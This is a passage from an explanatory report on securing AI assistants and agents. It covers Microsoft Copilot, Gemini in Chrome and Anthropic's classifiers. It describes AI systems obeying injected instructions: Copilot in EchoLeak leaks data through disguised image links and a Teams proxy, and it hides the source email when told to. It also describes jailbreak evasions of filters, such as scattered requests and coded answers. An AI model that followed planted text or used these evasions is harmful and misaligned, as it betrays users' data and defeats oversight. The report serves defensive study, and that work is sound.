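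By default, the records leave out prompts, file paths and command details. For a theft like PromptArmor's, they would probably show that Claude had run a command successfully and which folder the user had connected, but they would not show which file was taken or where it was sent. A company can turn on fuller records for sessions that employees start in the desktop app, but those records contain sensitive material. Sessions started on the web or a phone provide only the basic records.

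In May 2026 Anthropic described the exports as a way to retrieve logs after the fact and admitted this was not the same as live monitoring. Its newer guide calls them a real-time stream. A faster stream could alert a security team while a session is still running, but the export can't stop an upload, which some EDR software could do on an ordinary computer. Anthropic tells companies whose compliance rules depend on seeing inside their computers to account for this before they introduce Cowork. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall the desktop app.

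## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, can draw on most of what its user can open at work, whereas Claude Cowork can read only the folders a user connects. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and the company's internal websites. It then adds the most relevant passages to the text given to the language model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data.

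Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so a junior employee can't use it to read the chief executive's mail. These permissions don't keep out instructions from outsiders, who can't query a company's Copilot but can email its employees. If Copilot retrieves such an email while answering an employee's question, the model receives it along with the company's confidential material. If the model follows instructions in the email, it uses the employee's permissions on behalf of the sender.

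### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft (2025) describes defences that prevent injections, detect them, or limit the harm from those that succeed. Prevention begins with the system prompt, which tells the model how to treat outside text. A technique called Spotlighting helps the model recognise that text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing outside text before the model reads it, so that its origin stays visible. There are three ways to do this, shown here on the words "Send the file":

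| Mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting: marks at the start and end | `<<Send the file>>` |
| Datamarking: a special character between words | `Send^the^file` |
| Encoding: the whole text in a simple code | `Fraq gur svyr` |

The system prompt describes the marking and includes an instruction not to obey any text marked this way. In practice the delimiter is random, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the marked text. Encoding separates the outside text most clearly, but a model that makes mistakes in decoding it will also produce a poor summary.

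Next, a classifier called Prompt Shields looks for injected instructions. Microsoft trains it on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. The remaining layers limit what an injection can achieve if the model obeys it.

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and Spotlighting | Help the model recognise text it shouldn't obey | Probabilistic |
| Prompt Shields | Looks for injected instructions | Probabilistic |
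| Link and image restrictions | Remove untrusted links and images from answers | Deterministic |
| Browser content rules | Allow images only from approved domains | Deterministic |
| Permissions and data-protection labels | Keep chosen files away from Copilot | Deterministic |
| User consent | Makes the user approve an action, such as sending an email Copilot drafted | Software requires approval, but a person decides |

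The labels come from Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for managing company data. An administrator can, for example, stop Copilot from summarising files with a certain label. This works reliably only for files that have the right label, which is hard to ensure in a company with millions of documents.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but calls deterministic detection of injections an open research problem. It therefore tries to design products so that an injection causes no harm even if it gets past the classifier.

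### How one email got through

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw that let an attacker steal data through Copilot by sending an email. They named it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. They published their findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the recipient didn't have to open the email or click anything. However, the recipient did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by covering many common office topics in one long message (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

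The email first had to pass Microsoft's injection classifier, and it did because it read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI. Such emails are hard to flag because ordinary office mail is full of instructions, and Ravia adds that there are few good examples of real injections for training a classifier.

The model then followed the instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends marking outside text as a remedy. If Copilot was already marking the email with Spotlighting, that didn't stop the model from obeying.

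The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, so the planted instructions made it put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter recognised only the most common way of writing them, so the researchers used another. The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load automatically, so the data could be stolen without the user clicking anything.

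The browser's content rules should have stopped the image from loading, because the attacker's server wasn't an approved domain. But the rules did approve Microsoft's own services, including a Teams service that would fetch content from outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. The upload through Cowork's allowlist exploited a similar weakness. ChatGPT's link check would probably have caught the EchoLeak address, because it compares the whole address, not just the domain.

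User consent didn't stop the attack because Copilot was only displaying an answer, which needs no approval. Copilot usually names its sources, but the planted text included an instruction to the reader not to mention the email. Copilot followed it, which hid the email's role.

The link filter and the browser rules were both deterministic, yet they failed along with the classifier. Aim's researchers knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Labels could still have reduced the loss by keeping Copilot from using some files.

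### The repair and the severity

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, considered the repair very slow. He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them.

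Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. This closes one route, but they warn that attackers can still disguise instructions in other ways, such as through subtle wording.

Official assessments of the flaw's severity differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5, or high. The lower score is based on the assumption that an attacker could cause a serious loss of confidentiality but couldn't alter data or affect systems beyond the vulnerable one.

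Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. In an assessment included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Customers would have struggled to check for past thefts, because the employee's browser would have shown only a request to a Microsoft service.

### Labelling data by trust and secrecy

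Gruss said agents have a basic design flaw because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". A group at Microsoft had already been working on a design that separates the two. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that applies a decades-old security technique to AI agents.

Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. In FIDES, one label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets labels at least as strict as each source's. A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is labeled untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

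Ordinary software then checks each action the model proposes against two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take an action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data.

A company can require one rule or both for each tool. In the researchers' tests, the agent could send an email if it satisfied either rule. This lets a user deliberately send a confidential file to someone new, but a planted instruction can't make the agent send one.

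Suppose a user asks the model to summarize her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to forward her mail to a stranger. Once the model has read that email, the software treats everything it decides as untrusted. The stranger also isn't allowed to read her mail, so the software blocks the transfer. Unfortunately, it would also block the summary if the manager wasn't allowed to read all the original emails.

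FIDES avoids many such mistaken blocks by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which receives only a placeholder for each email. The main model calls a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary, then sends the summary to the manager without reading it. Planted text can distort the summary but can't change who receives it. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023.

Some tasks require giving the main model information from the untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her inbox, the second model can report whether there is one, with its answer limited to yes or no so that it can't pass on a planted command. An attacker could still cause the agent to add a false meeting. If the main model needs more than a yes or no, it can read the email itself, but it then loses permission to take many actions.

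This design wouldn't automatically have stopped EchoLeak, which sent data out through an answer to the user. In their tests, Costa and colleagues checked the agent's use of tools but treated its answers as harmless. The design allows answers to be checked too, and preventing such a leak would require Copilot to check any answer that could make the browser contact another computer.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

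Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers excluded them after examining them. Across the tests, they excluded cases in which the software had blocked the action, the rules permitted it, or the planted text had only changed the wording of an answer. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but a planted hotel recommendation could still reach the user.

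The rules also blocked honest work. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with the rules | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

FIDES lost only 5.5 percentage points in office work but 40 in banking. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to make a payment. The rules deliberately block this because the software can't tell a genuine bill from a forged one. Hiding text also makes weaker models fail more often. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks, compared with 68% with o1.

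The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because few companies would let an unprotected agent make bank transfers without human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how often an agent needed that approval. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action would break a rule.

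The same paper introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the rules so it can plan with them in mind. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten, but a careless answer could allow ten harmful actions.

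No attacks succeeded against Prudentia, but the AgentDojo result assumes that people reject every harmful request they see. Most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment failed to do that. In a separate test on simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack without needing any approvals, but the tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and didn't require the agent to read what strangers had written.

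The labels may be a bigger obstacle in a real company. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear, and a wrong label can make the rules useless. FIDES also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop a malicious prompt that an employee pasted in. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer a little private information.

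In July 2025, Microsoft described FIDES as research that would contribute to its next generation of defences. Microsoft's current guidance recommends that organisations building AI systems use information-flow control.

### Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to steal data through Copilot. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw from June that required a single click. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an outsider ongoing control of a Copilot session. The attacker could read each answer and decide what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's instructions were fixed when the email was sent. The attack also led to an escape from Copilot's sandbox.

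That same month, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another leak, CoSnitch, which planted instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed the leak on its servers.

On 3 December, the team that had found EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Each began with an email, and the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot's sandbox failed to block outgoing traffic as intended. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

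The image route is especially troubling because Microsoft had already closed one version of it after EchoLeak. In 2025 Microsoft said that it responds to such reports by fixing the reported flaw and looking for variants, but ReLeak shows that the company missed at least one.

In its current guidance, Microsoft tells organisations to expect some injections to succeed and says no single defence is enough. Companies that build their own AI applications can use Spotlighting through the Prompt Shields classifier, and their security teams can receive its alerts in Microsoft's Defender software.

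Reddy and Gujral report that the EchoLeak repairs added an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Where it applies, this should stop an attack that begins with a stranger's email, even if the classifier would have missed it. It wouldn't stop an attack that begins with a document an employee has saved. It would also prevent a salesperson from asking Copilot what a customer had written.

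## Gemini in Chrome: a second model and limits on which sites an agent can reach

Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly reads a company's own mail and files, but an agent in a web browser can read almost anything on the web while the user is logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. Google launched such an agent, auto browse, in 2026 as part of Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into its browser. Auto browse opens pages, clicks and fills in forms to complete a task.

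Browsers normally keep sites apart. Under a rule called the same-origin policy, a shop's page can't read the webmail open in the next tab. An agent can get around this separation because it can work in both tabs with the user's logins. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents. The attacker's instructions can be in an advertisement or a customer review, even on an honest site.

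### Training Gemini on attacks

Google's first protection is the model's training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions. In each test, a simulated user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of an email or calendar event that contains planted text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini emails the private information to the attacker or writes it into a calendar event that the attacker can see. The attacker doesn't know what the user has said, so one planted text has to work in many different conversations.

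The researchers automated the search for such texts in three ways. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a model writes variations and the software keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the harmful action. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements based on how likely Gemini is to comply. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make compliance more likely. A highly successful attack against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10 to create.

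They then generated many thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which Gemini ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. Gemini 2.5 trained on these pairs, and also through reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the lesson carried over to an unfamiliar tool. These are the percentages of test conversations in which the best text from each method worked:

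| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average drop is about 47 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 still scored as well as other leading models on a public ranking of general ability. Training almost eliminated attacks that rely on random text but was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training. They had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

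The attacks in the table were developed against the same model they were tested on. Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, and the researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had run only this test. The 18% isn't directly comparable with the 94.6% in the table, because it is the rate across a whole collection of attacks, while the 94.6% is the rate for the best text that TAP found, which is the only one an attacker needs.

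Other defences also looked better against fixed attacks than against attacks adapted to them. The researchers tested eight of them on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack worked at least as well as the fixed one. The fixed attack worked better in the other eight, so a careful test needs both kinds.

One of the simplest defences, a warning to the model after the retrieved text not to reveal private information, did best in the hardest test. It cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, the warning could obstruct a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent, and the researchers suspect that it works better in their simple tests than it would against complex attacks.

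These figures are all for models from early 2025, tested without Google's surrounding safeguards. Google has kept training Gemini on known attacks since then, so the figures are a poor estimate for the model in Chrome today. They still show that training alone left large gaps, which is why Google added protections outside the model.

### A critic that doesn't see the page

In December 2025, Google announced a design for Chrome that uses two models. One, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action, such as clicking a button. Google marks the web content with Spotlighting, as Microsoft does in Copilot, but an attacker may still fool the planner with text on a page.

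A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata describing the action, but not the raw content of the page. It decides only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try another way. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

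The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works on the same principle. Parker names two other influences: the two-model arrangement that Willison proposed, and CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that treats the language model as untrusted. Chrome's version is less strict than Microsoft's FIDES, in which the main model usually doesn't read untrusted text. A browser agent would have trouble working that way because it has to see a page to know where to click. Letting the agent read pages makes it more useful, but its protection then depends on the critic's judgement.

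### Limits on reading and acting

The critic checks one action at a time. Google's other main protection, Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent can use during a task. An origin is roughly a site's address without the individual page, so `https://mail.example` and `https://shop.example` are different origins.

The full design limits the agent to two sets of origins. It can read from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. It can see data only from these two sets, and can pass that data only to read-writable origins. If someone asks the agent to order the ingredients in a recipe from a grocer, the recipe site should be read-only, the grocer's site should be read-writable, and the user's bank should be in neither set.

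Software called a gating function decides which origins are relevant. Like the critic, it doesn't receive untrusted web content. The planner can propose a new site but can't add it without the gating function's approval. Chrome can also hide parts of a page from the model. Many advertisements sit in iframes, which display content from another site, and the model doesn't receive the content of an iframe whose origin isn't permitted.

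Parker says Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, because it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the agent. That version therefore had no separate limit on reading. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026), a product director at Google, says Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but doesn't mention a read-only set.

When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public address. This check is deterministic, much like ChatGPT's link check.

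### The injection classifier and the confirmations

A classifier runs at the same time as the planner and scans every page the agent processes for planted instructions. If it finds an attack, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Google acknowledges that the classifier can't catch every attack.

Chrome also involves the user at three points:

- **Sensitive sites:** the agent asks before it opens certain sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list.
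- **Sign-ins:** the agent asks before Chrome logs in to a site with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The model never sees the password itself.
- **Consequential actions:** before it makes a payment, sends a message or does something similar, the agent tries to pause and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step.

The user can follow the agent's steps in a work log, and can stop the task or take over at any time.

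### A shopping task with a planted instruction

Suppose Maya asks Gemini to find a plain blue T-shirt for under $25 on `shop.example` and put it in her basket. One customer review contains an instruction to open her email, find her latest bank message and paste it into a reply to the review.

The origin sets don't hide the review, because it is part of the shop's own page. The classifier may detect the instruction and block any action based on it. If it doesn't, the planner may still ignore the review because of its training.

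If the review misleads the planner, it will next propose opening `mail.example`. That site isn't in the set for this task, so Chrome uses a variant of the critic to check whether it is relevant. Chrome gives this checker Maya's request for a T-shirt and the planner's proposal to open her email, but not the review, so the attacker's explanation of why the email is necessary can't influence it. The checker should reject the proposal, and the agent would then go back to looking for T-shirts without having seen any of her mail.

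The confirmations might not have helped at that point. Maya is already logged in to her email, so Chrome doesn't need to sign in for her, and a list of banking and medical sites may not include webmail. Posting the reply should trigger a confirmation, but by then the agent would have read the message.

Suppose Maya had instead asked for the T-shirt that her friend Ben recommended in an email. Her mail would then be relevant, so the agent could read it and also type on the shop's site. The origin sets would no longer separate the bank message from the review form. Her protection would depend on the critic rejecting a reply to a review as unrelated to buying a shirt, or on Maya reading the confirmation before the agent posts the reply.

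### Where the design is weak

The critic can miss an attack that fits the task. If the planted review steers the agent to an overpriced blue T-shirt from a particular seller, adding it to the basket still matches Maya's request. The critic can't detect that the review is misleading, because Google deliberately withholds the review from it. A vague request makes such attacks harder to catch, because nearly any action could seem to serve it.

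The page may also influence the critic indirectly, through the planner. Parker says only that web content can't poison the critic directly. The planner writes its proposal after reading the page, so an attacker who controls the planner may be able to influence how the proposal describes the action. The risk depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify in detail.

Google DeepMind had already tested a similar idea. One of the eight defences on Gemini 2.0 was a separate model that was given only the user's request and Gemini's response, with the untrusted text removed. Shi and colleagues describe such classifiers as middling, even against attacks that weren't adapted to evade them. They also warn that the classifiers may do worse against attacks that need several steps, since the tests involved only one harmful action. The results suggest that hiding the attacker's text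 from a model isn't enough to make its judgments reliable, though they don't test Chrome's critic, which Google built later for a different setting.

The browser can enforce the site limits strictly, but they also depend on a model that helps decide which sites to include. The user doesn't draw up the list, although she can share a page with the agent. If the gating function is too strict, it will block legitimate tasks, such as comparing prices at an unfamiliar shop. A function that is too permissive will give a tricked agent more places to take data from and send it to. Google expected to adjust the function to reduce friction, which could make it more permissive.

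Limits based on origins are also coarse. A webmail site holds strangers' emails and the user's private messages at the same origin, so these limits can't separate them. The same applies to social networks and document-sharing sites.

An agent that stops for confirmation at the payment page can't finish the shopping while its user is asleep, and people who see many such requests stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did. Google limits the number of requests by asking mainly about sensitive steps. This should keep people more alert, but for payments and messages the software first has to recognise that a step is sensitive. In December 2025 Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before such steps. By August 2026 Berschadski was describing Chrome as the enforcement mechanism that requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have strengthened the check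 since December, but Berschadski doesn't describe a change.

Google tests the layers together by running automated attacks on the agent, as OpenAI does with Atlas. Its system starts with attacks written by security researchers, uses language models to generate more, and puts them on malicious test sites. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as the theft of login details. Engineers use the success rate to check whether a change to Chrome has made the agent more or less secure. Parker and Berschadski explain how the layers should work, but neither gives this rate, which would show how often an attack gets past all of them. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

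### A flaw in the panel itself

In October 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Google about a flaw in Chrome's Gemini side panel that none of these layers addressed. The panel loads Google's Gemini web page and gives it powers that ordinary pages lack, such as reading local files and taking screenshots.

Many browser extensions, such as ad blockers, have permission to alter web pages. Chrome correctly let them alter the Gemini page in an ordinary tab, but it failed to stop them when the same page loaded in the panel. As soon as the user opened Gemini there, a malicious extension could run its own code in the panel and use the panel's powers to read files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone without asking.

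The attack didn't involve deceiving a model, so neither the training nor a critic would have prevented it. Unit 42 points out that adding a complex new component to a browser can bring back old kinds of security flaws. Unit 42's parent company sells a competing browser for businesses, but Google reproduced the flaw and fixed it in early January 2026.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The same researcher later used the idea against four other products, including Microsoft's Edge and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. In those four, the attacker could control the AI agent, which wasn't possible in Chrome. This difference isn't strong evidence for Google's design, because Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 143 and, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and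 Education release notes*, auto browse didn't reach its first users until Chrome 144. All the attacks were demonstrations, and they would have worked only if the victim already had the malicious extension installed.

### Company controls and wider release

An employer may not want to leave the choice of sites to Google's gating function. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, lists three policies for auto browse:

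| Policy | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `GeminiActOnWebSettings` | Whether employees can use auto browse |
| `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` | Sites where the agent may act |
| `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` | Sites where the agent may not act |

A company could use the last policy to keep the agent off its payroll site, even if a model would have judged the site relevant. Administrators have to make these choices themselves. Google turns on the Gemini assistant in Chrome unless an organisation has disabled it (Google, 2026).

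Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid edition, also applies a company's data-loss rules to agents. These rules can block attempts to send financial or personal data to public AI services. The agent gets no more access than the employee has, though EchoLeak showed that an attacker can still do a lot of damage within that limit. Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent visited, for use in later investigations.

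Google announced in April 2026 that the auto browse agent was available to eligible business users in the United States, but according to its help page in May, accounts managed by an employer still didn't have it. In August, Berschadski described employees using it.

The agent has also reached more consumers. It came to Android phones in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and to India by October. Google still warned Indian users about web pages with instructions meant to manipulate agents (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). On 4 December, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was extending the agent to subscribers on a cheaper plan in both countries.

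Google may add stricter permissions. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reports a November proposal for restricted sessions, in which AI agents in Chrome would need authorisation before they open a page, click or run a script. If the user had to approve each click, the agent would save little work. A permission covering one site for one task would be less tedious, and would let the user, rather than a model, decide whether her email is relevant to a T-shirt order.

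## Stopping dangerous requests: filters, weaker substitutes and verified users at Anthropic and OpenAI

The user was the victim in the attacks on Copilot, Cowork and Chrome, but is the attacker in a jailbreak. The harm is usually in the answer itself, such as advice on growing a dangerous virus or code for breaking into a company's network. Sandboxes and allowlists do little against this, because the product is supposed to deliver its answer to the person who asked. The company has to judge the conversation or decide who may use the model.

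Judging requests is hard because criminals and professionals often ask for the same thing. A hospital's security team and an extortion gang may both want to know how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's software. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives two examples from medicine. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

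### Why trained refusals were too weak

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, measured how well this training works on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The test was demanding because the researchers had kept only jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training.

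They also took a sample of prompts that people had written to attack Claude, and compared different levels of protection:

| Protection | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and a filter on the user's input | 2% |
| Trained refusals and filters on both input and output | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers disguised their questions so heavily that they changed the meaning. Training lowered the rate of harmful answers by only about two percentage points, and the filters stopped nearly all the remaining ones.

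Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field and in effect give the attacker a model without safeguards. Someone with no scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. One leaked answer is therefore much less useful to that person than a method that reliably gets answers about every step.

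Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of completing a ten-step process would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because the steps aren't independent and a determined attacker can try again or look elsewhere.

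### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's filters are classifiers it has trained to recognise dangerous conversations. The training starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden material may block anything that mentions chemistry.

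Anthropic turns the rules into training data as follows:

1. A model without safety training writes questions covering each permitted and forbidden category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software produces many variations by translating and rephrasing the text or adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model invents new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. Anthropic adds a large collection of ordinary, harmless conversations, which it gets from contractors and not from its users.

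If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples. It doesn't have to wait for real attacks or retrain Claude itself.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before Claude answers. It looks for forbidden requests and for attempts to make Claude reply in code, which could hide the answer from the second classifier.

The output classifier reads only Claude's answer, and it works while Claude is writing so that users can start reading before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. Claude stops writing the first time this estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

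During training, Anthropic first scores each estimate p<sub>t</sub> separately, then gradually switches to scoring the highest estimate so far, max(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>t</sub>). This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high estimate ends the answer and later ones can't restart it.

### The first red-teaming programme

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safety training.

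None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best participant succeeded on six questions by combining several reports.

In many of the better results, participants exploited the scoring by getting Claude to write very long answers, which collected points through their length but would have been less useful to a real attacker. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

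The prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. Anthropic then built a new version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In the automated chemical-weapons test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time with trained refusals alone and under 5% of the time with the new version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

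The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours refused 44% of traffic, while the improved version faced only automated attacks. The improved version was also more likely to refuse people with questions about chemistry, and a version covering all the weapons the prototype covered refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in having two separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text. They got past the output classifier by having Claude answer in coded language, which looked innocent because the classifier couldn't see the question.

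Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. This difference between disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find ones that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking as Claude writes. Coded language is easier to recognise next to the message that set up the code, and a dangerous request split into pieces often becomes obvious once Claude starts putting them together.

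The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair because a larger model had to read every answer. To save money, Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on about 10%. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm from it only leads to a second check.

### Cheap probes inside the model

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Ye and colleagues used to study how models confuse user text with tool output. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe reuses them:

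p<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · a<sub>t</sub> + b)

Here a<sub>t</sub> contains the activations from all of the model's layers at token t. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

This takes very little computation because Claude has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

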